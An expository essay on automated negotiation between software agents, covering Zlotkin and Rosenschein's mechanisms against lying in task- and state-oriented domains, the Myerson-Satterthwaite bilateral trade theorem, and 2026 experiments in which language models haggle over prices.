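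One of their remedies is to let agents offer packages. In Chicken, a driver could offer an even chance of the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves, provided the other matches the whole package. Neither driver could then accept only the favourable half. The package would be worth 3.5 to each driver, more than the arbiter's draw among three outcomes. Rosenschein and Genesereth also apply the idea to the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. There, the package gives each an expected utility of 1.5. Agents that know they will play several games can also bargain over all of them at once, so that one gets its way in one game and the other in another.

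But packages don't remove the incentive to hold out. A driver could ask for a 60% chance of its favourite outcome instead of 50%, and Rosenschein and Genesereth again rule this out by assuming that the two agents bargain similarly.

### What the agents still had to know

These papers no longer assumed that agents share goals, but they mostly still assumed that agents know each other's goals, since the matrix for each game lists both agents' payoffs. Rosenschein's thesis, *Rational Interaction* (1985), lets an agent make various assumptions about others' goals and rationality, but the agent still needs a source for those assumptions.

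An agent that knows only its own payoffs can still include its favourite outcome in its offers and leave out any outcome that is no better for it than having no deal. It needs to know the other side's payoffs to identify outcomes that are worse for everyone, or offers that have no chance of being accepted.

Suppose the two farms use offer groups to agree on the harvester. If each agent offers every deal that beats hiring a contractor, North offers all five deals and South offers all but A. The arbiter then picks from B, C, D and E, with a 1 in 4 chance of choosing D, the wasteful one. On average North gets 5.5 and South gets 7, whereas deal C would have given them 6 and 7.

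They can do better by being choosier. If North insists on at least 6 and South on at least 7, only C satisfies both. But if North insists on 8 while South insists on 7, they reach no deal and each hires a contractor. Whether 8 is greedy or sensible depends on South's reservation value, which North doesn't know. If South would settle for 5, insisting on 8 gets North its four days.

After moving to the Hebrew University, Rosenschein worked with Gilad Zlotkin on agents whose tasks are private and on what such agents can gain by lying.

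## Agents with a shared map and private tasks

Two postal workers, Ada and Ben, each get a bag of letters to deliver on foot before returning to the post office. Both know the map and the length of every road. The letters weigh nothing, so only the distance walked matters. The two can exchange letters before they set out. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) used this problem to study software agents that know everything about their shared environment except each other's tasks. Two programs that need some of the same database records are in a similar position, as are neighbours who drive their children to some of the same schools.

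A deal divides all the letters between Ada and Ben. Each one's utility is the distance they would have walked alone minus the distance they walk under the deal. If they fail to agree, they deliver their own letters and both get a utility of 0. Neither can be worse off than if the other weren't there, so they only have to bargain over how to share the savings.

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives an example with two houses in different directions from a post office, one 1 unit away and the other 2 units away. Ada and Ben each have a letter to deliver to each house. The round trips are 2 and 4 units, so each of them would walk 6 units working alone.

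| Ada visits | Ben visits | Ada walks | Ben walks | Utility to Ada | Utility to Ben | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both (no deal) | both (no deal) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| far house | near house | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| near house | far house | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| neither | both | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Every deal in the table saves 6 units in total. Two deals tie for the largest Nash product, and a coin toss between them saves each worker 3 units on average.

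### Conceding step by step

Suppose for now that Ada and Ben can see each other's letters and bargain under the monotonic concession protocol that Zlotkin and Rosenschein used. In each round, both propose a deal at the same time, choosing only from deals that are individually rational and Pareto-optimal. Neither may ask for more than in the previous round. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends without a deal.

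The agents reach agreement when one offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do this in the same round, the offer with the larger Nash product is chosen, and a coin toss breaks a tie. The negotiation must end because there are finitely many deals and every round but the last involves a concession.

The protocol leaves open who should concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein took their answer from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Suppose Ada thinks there is a probability p that Ben will stand firm. If she also stands firm, she expects (1 − p) times the utility of her own offer, whereas accepting Ben's offer gives her its utility for certain. Standing firm is therefore worthwhile as long as p is no greater than

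**(utility to Ada of her own offer − utility to Ada of Ben's offer) ÷ utility to Ada of her own offer**

This ratio measures Ada's willingness to risk conflict. It is set at 1 if her own offer is worth nothing to her. An agent using the Zeuthen strategy first offers the deal it likes best, and concedes whenever its willingness to risk conflict is no higher than the other agent's. It concedes just enough that the other agent would have to concede next.

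In the example, the negotiation goes like this:

1. Ada proposes that Ben deliver everything, and Ben proposes that Ada does. Each would get 6 from their own offer and 0 from the other's, so both ratios are (6 − 0) ÷ 6 = 1. Both have to concede.
2. Each now proposes to take the near house and leave the other the far one. Each would get 4 from their own offer and 2 from the other's, so both ratios are (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = 1/2. Both have to concede again.
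3. Each offers to take the far house. Both are now offering more than the other is asking for, the Nash products are equal, and they toss a coin.

The harvester negotiation is less symmetric. North opens with deal B, which gives gains of 6 to North and 2 to South, while South opens with E, which gives 1 to North and 7 to South. North's ratio is 5/6 and South's is 5/7, so South concedes and proposes C, with gains of 4 each. The ratios are now 1/3 for North and 1/2 for South, so North concedes and they agree on C.

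That is the Nash bargaining solution. The agents reach it because the one with the lower ratio concedes, and a little algebra shows that this is always the agent whose current offer has the smaller Nash product. South's opening offer had a product of 7 and North's had 12, so South conceded first. South's next offer had a product of 16, so North conceded next. The concessions continue until one agent makes an offer with the largest possible product.

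The last step has a flaw, however. If Ben knows that Ada will concede after the second round, he can stand firm and get 4 for certain instead of 3 on average. If Ada reasons the same way, they both walk 6. The Zeuthen strategy is therefore not an equilibrium when the agents can propose only fixed divisions of the letters.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein repaired it by having agents randomise at this point. In the example, each would concede with probability 2/3. They would then fail to agree 1 time in 9, and each would gain 2.67 on average instead of 3. If the agents can also propose lotteries during the negotiation, the original Zeuthen strategy is an equilibrium and the agents can avoid this loss.

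### Hidden letters and phantom letters

All of this requires both agents to know which deals are Pareto-optimal, and so to know each other's letters. If the bags are closed, the simplest solution is for both agents to announce their letters and bargain as if the announcements were true. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that agents keep their promises and that any agent caught lying is heavily penalized. But a lie can be detected only during the negotiation.

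Suppose Ada hides her letter for the near house. She then appears to need a walk of only 4 and to gain nothing from taking the far house. The deal with the largest Nash product therefore sends her to the near house and Ben to the far one. Ben gives her his letter for the near house, and she delivers it with the hidden one. She walks 2 and gains 4, compared with an average of 3 if she had been honest. Ben's gain falls from 3 to 2.

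An agent can gain even more by hiding a letter. In an example from 1989, the roads form a ring 8 units long. Ben has a letter for the house opposite the post office. Ada has one for a house 1 unit from the post office in one direction and another for a house 3 units away in the other. Each would walk 8 units alone, so if both are honest, they toss a coin for who walks the whole ring, and each saves 4 on average. If Ada hides the letter for the nearer house, she appears to need only 6 units and can't be expected to walk 8. Ben then has to deliver both announced letters and saves nothing, while Ada walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6.

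Ada can also invent a letter. Suppose the road past the near house in the first example continues for 3 more units to a third house, and Ada claims to have a letter for it. Ben would have to walk 8 to get there and back, which is more than his own letters require, so he won't agree to go. Ada therefore has to take that road, and since it passes the near house, Ben takes the far one. She then turns back at the near house, having walked 2 and gained 4. Ben can't check whether she delivered this phantom letter.

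Ada needs to know a lot about Ben's letters to choose these lies well. If Ben had a letter only for the near house, for example, honest bargaining over fixed divisions would give Ada an average gain of 1, but hiding her own letter for that house would give her no gain because there would be nothing left to exchange. Zlotkin and Rosenschein still wanted honesty to be the best policy for an agent who knows everything.

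### Tossing a coin for the whole round

Their main remedy was to let agents agree on lotteries. In an all-or-nothing deal, a weighted coin toss decides which agent delivers all the letters while the other stays at the post office. Such a deal is always possible in the delivery problem because one combined round is never longer than two separate ones.

The agents weight the coin so that they share the expected savings equally. Let a and b be the distances that Ada and Ben appear to need to walk alone, and J the length of a round that delivers everything. Together they save a + b − J, so Ada's expected walk is (J + a − b) ÷ 2. In the example with two houses, her expected walk is 3 if both are honest.

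If Ada hides her letter for the near house, a falls from 6 to 4 and her expected share of the announced work falls to 2. She now delivers everything with probability 1/3. But when Ben makes the round, she still has to take her hidden letter to the near house, a walk of 2. This adds 1.33 on average, for a total of 3.33, so she would have done better to be honest. On the ring, the same change reduces what she gains by lying to 3.75, just below the 4 she gains by being honest.

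Ada now risks being caught if she invents a phantom letter. With the imaginary third house included, J and a are both 12, and Ada has to make the round with probability 3/4. Otherwise Ben makes it and asks for a letter that does not exist. Even without a penalty, the lie would raise Ada's expected walk from 3 to 4.5.

The all-or-nothing rule matters here because without it, agents could also agree on lotteries over who gets which part of a divided round. After Ada hides her letter, sending her to the near house for certain gives both workers an apparent gain of 2, the same as the all-or-nothing lottery. If the mechanism picks between these deals at random, Ada's real gain averages 3.33, again more than the 3 she would get by being honest.

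In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that an agent never gains by hiding letters or inventing phantom ones if agents always settle on the all-or-nothing deal, and conjectured that the same holds for lotteries in general. The 1996 article gives a counterexample to the conjecture with six houses, in which hiding a letter raises an agent's average gain from 4 to about 4.17.

The article also describes a lie that still works under the all-or-nothing rule. A decoy is an invented letter that the liar could produce if asked, perhaps by writing a note to the householder. In the example, Ada would walk 6 alone, Ben would walk 4, and a combined round takes 7. Each gains 1.5 if both are honest.

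Ada then claims to have a letter for a house that she would pass on her own route. Her own route still appears to take 6, but the house is out of the way on the combined round, which now appears to take 9. The agents agree that Ada will make the combined round with probability 11/18 instead of 9/14. If she has to go, she skips the decoy letter and walks 7. If Ben has to go, she writes the decoy letter and he walks 9. Ada's gain rises by 0.22 to 1.72, while Ben's falls by 1 to 0.5.

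This lie requires much less knowledge than the others. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, an agent that knows only that its own tasks take more work than the other agent's can create a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it.

### Where honesty is the best policy

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such problems task-oriented domains. Each agent has a list of tasks that it could complete alone, and any set of tasks takes the same effort whoever does them. How well a mechanism deters lying depends on how effort combines across sets of tasks.

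- **Subadditive:** doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. This is true of the delivery problem on any map, provided the workers have to return to the post office. Without that requirement, two houses 1 unit away in opposite directions would cost 1 each but 3 together.
- **Concave:** an extra task never adds more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. Ada's decoy violated this condition by adding nothing to her own route but 2 to the combined round. Database queries satisfy it, as do deliveries on a map without loops.
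- **Modular:** the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. This holds if every house has its own road from the post office, or if agents send faxes and pay once for each number they dial.

Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The table covers all mechanisms that lead two agents to the deal with the largest Nash product. "Can pay" means that an agent can gain by lying in at least one situation.

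| Domain | Permitted deals | Hiding a task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | fixed divisions | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | any lottery | can pay | never pays, given a large enough penalty | can pay |
| Subadditive | all-or-nothing | never pays | never pays, given a large enough penalty | can pay |
| Concave | fixed divisions | can pay | can pay | can pay |
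| Concave | any lottery | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Concave | all-or-nothing | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | fixed divisions | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | any lottery | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | all-or-nothing | never pays | never pays | never pays |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagined engineers from rival companies meeting to choose a standard for their agents. If the engineers can show that their problem is concave, they can use all-or-nothing deals and stop worrying about any of these kinds of lies, including combinations. These deals do not increase the expected walking distance. However, one worker does all the walking, so the last letter may arrive later. A deal that looks fair before the coin toss may also not feel fair to the loser.

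### Agents that want different final states

Ada's deliveries never get in Ben's way. But if a couple share one car and both need to get to work, one can ruin the other's plan by driving off in it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, also published in 1996, studied agents whose actions have side effects like this. An agent's goal here is a set of acceptable final states of the world, any of which satisfies it.

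An agent may now have to do more work because of the other agent, so the cost of acting alone is no longer a suitable baseline for utility. Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead used the agent's worth, the highest expected cost it would accept to achieve its goal. If a deal achieves the goal, its utility is that worth minus the agent's expected cost.

The examples use blocks in numbered slots on a table. Picking up or putting down a block costs 1. In a cooperative situation, both agents are better off than they would be alone. Suppose Ada wants the white block moved from slot 1 to slot 2, and Ben wants the black block moved from slot 2 to slot 1. Alone, each would have to move the other block out of the way first, at a cost of 4 each. Together, they each lift one block and put it down in its new slot, at a cost of 2 each.

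In a compromise situation, both agents would rather be alone, but they prefer a deal to leaving the world as it is. Suppose Ada wants the white block in slot 2 and Ben wants the black block in slot 1, and neither block may touch the table. Each could do this alone with 2 units of effort by using the other's block as a base. To satisfy both, they have to bring in two grey blocks as bases, which takes 8 units in total, 6 for one agent and 2 for the other.

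If Ada's worth is 3 and Ben's is 6, there is 1 unit of utility to share. A lottery that gives Ada the easy role with probability 7/8 splits it equally, so each gains 1/2. Ada's expected cost is then 2.5 and Ben's is 5.5. Ben can expect to do more of the work only because his worth is higher, so he has good reason to understate it.

In a conflict situation, no deal can achieve both goals with an amount of work the agents will accept. For example, Ada might want the white block on top of the black one, while Ben wants the black block on top of the white one. They can toss a coin to decide whose goal to achieve. A fair coin gives the largest Nash product however much each goal is worth to its agent, so they can agree to use one without knowing how much the other cares. However, the agent with less to gain still wins half the time.

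Agents in conflict may also share part of a goal. In one example, Ada and Ben want the same block moved to different slots, but both also want another stack of two blocks reversed. Each would need 10 operations alone and has a worth of 12. If they toss a coin immediately and the winner does everything, each gains (12 − 10) ÷ 2 = 1 on average. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss, the winner needs only 2 more operations. The average gain is (12 − 2) ÷ 2 − 2 = 3. (The paper gives 4, but this overlooks the loser's share of the joint work. Its general formula gives 3.)

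Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal. Agents may prefer one even when they could achieve both goals. In a larger example, each agent's goal is worth 26, and achieving both goals costs each agent an average of 24, for a gain of 2. Alternatively, the agents can do only the shared part together, at a cost of 4 each, and toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. Completing it costs the winner another 10, so the winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, for an average gain of 4. If each goal is worth more than 30, achieving both gives the higher average gain.

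The agents can also toss the coin first and then work together on the winner's goal. Suppose each wants a different stack reversed and the other's left alone. Each goal is worth 10 to the agent that wants it and costs 8 to achieve alone, but working together costs each agent only 2. The winner then gains 8 and the loser loses 2, so the average gain is 3. Even though their goals are incompatible, this is more than the 2 each would gain in a world without the other.

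Private goals are harder to deal with here than private letters. Suppose Ada wants the black block on a grey one in slot 2, and Ben wants the white block on a grey one in slot 1, with both grey blocks on the table. Either goal would take 8 units of work alone. A joint plan achieves both for 8 units in total, with one agent doing 6 and the other 2. If each goal is worth 8 units of work to its owner, honest agents gain an average of 4 each.

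If Ada instead claims that any block will do as a base, she appears to need only 2 operations alone. Ben then has to take the role that takes 6 operations, so he gains 2 while Ada gains 6. She still gets what she really wants, because the only final state that satisfies both Ben's goal and her pretended one also satisfies her real one. In the letters example, Ada had to deliver any letter she hid, but here Ben achieves her hidden goal as a side effect. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism that makes agents reveal private goals honestly in state-oriented domains.

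### Known goals, private valuations

They made more progress on a case where the goals are public but their worths are private. When two robots meet at a narrow bridge, for example, each can see that the other wants to cross but not how long it is willing to wait. Under the proposed mechanisms, both agents declare a worth. If each declares a worth at least equal to the effort of achieving its goal alone, they share the apparent gain equally. If only one does, that agent can make a final offer or pursue its goal alone.

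The two mechanisms differ when both declarations are below the cost of acting alone. The strict mechanism then ends the negotiation with no deal. The tolerant mechanism lets the agents continue, since together they may be able to do what neither would do alone.

In the example with two grey bases, suppose both true worths are 10. Under either mechanism, each agent does best to declare 8, the cost of acting alone, as long as the other does the same. An agent that declares less lets the other make the decision. Both agents understate their worths but still carry out the joint plan, so the outcome is efficient.

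If both worths are really 7, neither goal is worth pursuing alone. The strict mechanism is stable, but it gives two agents that declare 7 nothing, although the joint plan would have given each a gain of 3. The tolerant mechanism gives them that gain but tempts agents to understate their worths. If Ada declares 3 while Ben declares 7, she gets the role that costs 2 and so gains 5, while Ben gains only 1. If both declare 3, their declarations add up to 6, less than the 8 that the plan costs, and they have no deal.

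Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that agents may not exploit the mechanism in practice because they don't know enough to do so. Ada would need to know that Ben's worth is also below 8 and predict what he will declare. But the mechanism then depends on the agents being poorly informed, and a program that meets the same opponents every day may learn enough to exploit it.

Both mechanisms can fail in compromise situations. In the earlier example with worths of 3 and 6, acting alone costs 2 each and the joint plan costs 8, so the agents are 4 short. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose that each agent raise its declaration by half the shortfall, to 4, unless its true worth is lower. Ada can declare only 3 and Ben declares 4. The total of 7 doesn't cover the joint plan's cost, so the negotiation fails. Had they known each other's worths, each would have gained 1/2. Ben would have declared more if he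 had known he needed to. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture, but do not prove, that semi-cooperative deals or similar lotteries would solve this problem.

### What the results depend on

The strongest results are for agents that hide very little from each other. Ada doesn't know which letters Ben has, but she knows that he wants to deliver them and that he values every unit of walking as she does. Once she learns his letters, she can calculate the utility of every deal to him. The strict and tolerant mechanisms drop this assumption about values, and neither gives agents a reason to declare their true worths. Economists had already found a similar problem in trade between a buyer and a seller.

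The lotteries assume that agents care only about averages, so that they prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. They also require both agents to be able to do each other's work with the same effort. If Ben walked with a limp, the two would no longer agree on how much effort a round takes, and he might have a new kind of private information to misreport.

Almost all the results are for two agents in a single negotiation. The agents have no money to compensate each other with, and someone must be able to enforce their promises. Enforcement is especially important for the lotteries, since an agent that has just lost the coin toss has good reason to back out of the deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also did not address the computation needed to find the best deals. In the delivery problem, even finding the shortest round is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which becomes very hard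 as the number of houses grows.

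## A buyer and a seller who know only their own values

North has an old trailer that South would like to buy. North knows the lowest price it would accept and South knows the highest price it would pay, but neither knows the other's figure. The two postal workers could calculate each other's utilities once they had seen each other's letters, but here the secret is the value itself, which the other side has no way to check.

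If South values the trailer more than North does, a sale at any price between their two values makes both better off. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under fairly ordinary conditions, no protocol can ensure that the two agents find such a price whenever one exists, even if they are clever and have plenty of time.

### The theorem and its conditions

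The theorem concerns a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who can pay money for it. Each trader knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw from a range, with odds known to both. The two draws are independent, so knowing its own value doesn't help a trader guess the other's. Every value between the ends of each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. The traders care only about their average gains, and a dollar is worth the same to them with or without the object.

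Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, under the conditions above, no protocol can meet four requirements at once. The object should end up with whichever trader values it more. Honest reporting should be a Bayesian equilibrium. Each trader, knowing only its own value, should expect to do at least as well as it would by not taking part. The seller should receive exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids, a month of emails and any protocol not yet invented, because its proof uses the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any protocol, we can imagine a referee to whom each trader privately reports its value. The referee works out what a trader with that value would have done in the original protocol and imposes the result. If North could gain by reporting a false value, it could also have gained in the original protocol by acting as if it had that value,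 so its original behaviour would not have been part of an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium with the referee, and the results are the same as before. To rule out every efficient protocol, it is enough to rule out the ones in which traders honestly report their values to a referee. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the theorem, the referee must be able to stick to the rules even after learning both values.

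### Why honesty costs too much

Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. If North's value is 0.3 and trade is efficient, North sells whenever South's value is higher, which happens 70% of the time.

North could instead claim a value of 0.4. It would then sell 60% of the time, on the terms meant for a seller with that value. Each time it sold, the trailer would be worth 0.1 less to North than to a seller who really had a value of 0.4. By lying, North would therefore expect to gain 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 more than that seller would. To keep North honest, the protocol has to let it expect at least as much from telling the truth.

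The same is true of a seller with value 0.4 who might claim 0.5, and so on up to a seller with value 1, who never sells. Adding up these rewards in ever smaller steps shows that a seller with value v must expect to gain at least (1 − v)² ÷ 2, which is 0.245 for North.

That amount equals the whole gain from North's sales. South's value is above 0.3 in 70% of cases, and in those cases it is 0.35 higher on average, so the sales create an average gain of 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. An honest North must get all of it. A buyer with value v could likewise claim a lower value, so it must expect to gain at least v² ÷ 2, which is also the whole gain from its trades.

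Efficient trade produces a gain half the time, and that gain averages 1/3, so the average gain over all possible values is 1/6. For both traders to be honest, each must get 1/6 on average, which adds up to 1/3 and leaves the protocol 1/6 short.

A referee with enough money could make up the difference. It would pay North the value South reports and charge South the value North reports. Neither farm's report would affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. The referee would lose about $167 per encounter on average, which equals the average gain from trade.

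For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

**∫ F₁(t) × (1 − F₂(t)) dt, from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest**

Here F₁(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t, and 1 − F₂(t) is the probability that the buyer's is above t. The integral is positive whenever the ranges overlap. If the buyer's lowest value is above the seller's highest, the two can trade at a fixed price in between.

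Gaps in the ranges can also make a fixed price work. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale and no others. The chain of small lies breaks because a seller whose value is 1 has no seller with a slightly higher value to imitate. But if every value in the two ranges has even a tiny probability density, full efficiency is again impossible.

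### Splitting the difference

Under the theorem, some gains from trade must be lost. A simple auction shows how much is lost when values lie between 0 and 1. Each trader writes down a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

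Neither trader should write down its true value. If North asks for exactly 0.3, the sales it would lose by asking slightly more are those at a price of about 0.3, which are worth almost nothing to it. On every other sale, the higher ask raises the price. So North should ask for more, up to the point where the lost sales matter as much as the better price. In one equilibrium, the two prices are:

- seller's ask = 2/3 of its value + 1/4
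- buyer's bid = 2/3 of its value + 1/12

We can check the seller's half using the fact that these bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If North asks for a, the chance of a sale is 3/2 × (3/4 − a), and the average price in a sale is 3a/4 + 3/16. North's expected profit is the chance of a sale times the difference between the average price and North's value. Choosing a to maximize this profit gives the formula for the ask.

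With a value of 0.3, North asks for 0.45. If South's value is 0.7, it bids 0.55 and they trade at 0.50. If South's value is 0.5, it bids about 0.42 and they don't trade, although a price of 0.40 would have left each 0.10 better off. In general, the farms trade only if South's value exceeds North's by at least 1/4.

This rules out 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the least valuable ones, so the farms still get 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, with these values, no voluntary protocol without a subsidy has an equilibrium that does better.

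The sale fails even though both farms know the rules and the odds and calculate perfectly. Afterward, they could work out each other's values from the bids and see what they had missed. Letting them try again would not help on average, because an auction followed by a second attempt is itself a protocol, and agents who expected a second attempt would bid differently in the first.

The auction has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, one with smooth bidding strategies and one in which bids jump. In a simple example of the second kind, the customary price is 1/2. South bids 1/2 if its value is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while North asks for 1/2 if its value is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. In another equilibrium, South always bids 0 and North always asks for 1, so they never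 trade.

So two programs can each play an equilibrium strategy and still not fit together:

| Strategies | Share of worthwhile sales made | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the linear bids | 56% | 84% |
| Both use the customary price | 50% | 75% |
| One uses each | 38% | 63% |
| Buyer always bids 0, seller always asks for 1 | 0% | 0% |

People seem to bargain fairly well in this setting. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids broadly resembled the linear ones.

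### Ways past the theorem

Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it. The most direct is a subsidy, but the sponsor has to trust the traders not to collude. If North reported 0 and South reported 1, the generous referee above would pay out $1,000, which the farms could share. For a marketplace that wants to make money instead, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the most profitable rule allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. That rule would realise half of the possible gains, and the marketplace would keep half of those.

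Another way is to stop traders from walking away. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient mechanisms that give traders reason to report their values honestly and need no subsidy, but a trader who knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. Two companies could commit their agents to such a mechanism before either knew its values, when both could still expect to gain.

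It also matters who owns the object at the start. The Ohio State notes work through a case in which each trader owns half. Both report their values, and whoever reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that reported value. This arrangement is honest, efficient and voluntary. Sellers are tempted to exaggerate the object's value and buyers to understate it, but here neither trader knows which they will be, so the two temptations cancel out.

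More traders also help, because a trader lies about its value to move the price, and in a large market it can hardly do so. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) studied how quickly one kind of auction approaches efficiency as the market grows. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many other economists have proved that the losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers becomes large. These results help in large markets, such as the market for wheat, but do little for two farms bargaining over one trailer.

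If the two values are correlated, a protocol can use one trader's report to check the other's. Suppose the price of steel affects both farms' values, so that a high value for one makes a high value for the other more likely. The protocol could require a seller who reports a high value to bet that the buyer's report will also be high. The odds can be fair for a seller who is telling the truth and bad for one who is lying, so the bet replaces some of the reward for honesty. But the designer has to know exactly how the two values are related, and the traders have to agree. If the relationship is weak, the stakes must be very large, so the bet only suits traders who don't mind risk and can't go bankrupt.

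For software agents, the most interesting condition is that the traders cannot prove their values, which the Ohio State notes call an implicit condition. Suppose North can prove its value, because a dealer has promised in writing to buy the trailer for $300. Showing South the letter would be unwise, since South could keep its own value secret and offer $310. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton studied would avoid this problem. North's program could commit to showing the letter only if South's program is committed to proving its own value and trading at the price halfway between the two values. Each program could check the other's commitment by reading its code before revealing anything. The farms would then trade whenever there was a gain from trade.

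This assumes that the values can be verified. A written offer from a dealer is good evidence, but often a value exists only in the owner's head. South's program can read the number that North's owner typed into North's program, which prevents North's program from misreporting it, but the owner may have typed a false number.

Some traders may also prefer secrecy. No trader loses by disclosing if the alternative is no sale. But if the alternative is the auction with linear bids, a seller with a value of 0 expects to gain 0.28 from the auction and only 0.25 from disclosing and splitting the difference. Any seller with a value below about 0.15 would prefer the auction, at least if South drew no conclusions from its refusal to disclose. A different division of the gains could persuade these sellers to disclose, but the two programs would have to agree on it first.

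### Language models that haggle over one price

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five language models bargain over items from Craigslist and Amazon. Each agent knew its own price limit and the item's description and past high and low prices. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could chat freely, but they made and accepted offers through separate commands, so it was always clear whether a price was binding.

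Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the items, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could suit both, but the agents didn't know which items these were. The results for the other 400 were as follows.

| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller |
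|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | about 92% | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made concessions quickly and closed the most deals. A high ask loses sales in the sealed-bid auction because it is final, but a seller who is haggling can lower it.

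The weaker models sometimes sold at a loss, even though they could refuse a deal that hurt them, as the theorem assumes traders can. When o3 was the buyer and no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for the gains that even the strongest models missed. It applies here, but for many of the items the loss it makes unavoidable is very small. For the Craigslist items, which made up 60% of the catalogue, the experimenters drew the seller's limit from a range of 60% to 90% of the low reference price, and the buyer's from a range of 40% to 210% of it. Two agents who knew these ranges could trade at 90% of the low price whenever the buyer was willing to pay that much. They would make only 89% of the worthwhile sales but realise about 98% of the possible gains, because the missed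 sales would be worth so little. The models did not know the ranges, and Bergemann and colleagues did not calculate what rational agents with the same information as the models would achieve, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall was unavoidable.

They also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then negotiated against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them partly for their share of the gain.

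Imitation taught the models to hold out for a larger share of the gain. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model increased its share from 22.4% to 40.8%. But as a seller, the 14B model closed only 49.3% of the worthwhile deals, down from 97.3%. The trained sellers' average share did not rise above 68% at any price level, so the 14B seller captured at most about a third of the possible gains, compared with 38% before training. Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. The 14B seller closed 99.0% of deals, and its share fell back to 40.2%, close to its original 39.4%.

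When no worthwhile deal existed, the 8B seller made losing deals with o3-mini in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the increase after reinforcement learning to the reward. A model got nothing for its share whether it walked away or made a losing deal, so the reward did not favor walking away.

### A supply chain with a known equilibrium

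Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared language models with an equilibrium. In their game, a retailer buys goods from a supplier. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The supplier thinks both are equally likely. Each unit costs the supplier 30, and the retailer sells it for 60. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds.

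Both agents know how much value each of them loses when a deal is delayed. If an agent's discount factor is 0.9, for instance, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and updates its beliefs after every offer.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table covers the 2,160 in the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself.

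| | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible profit | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
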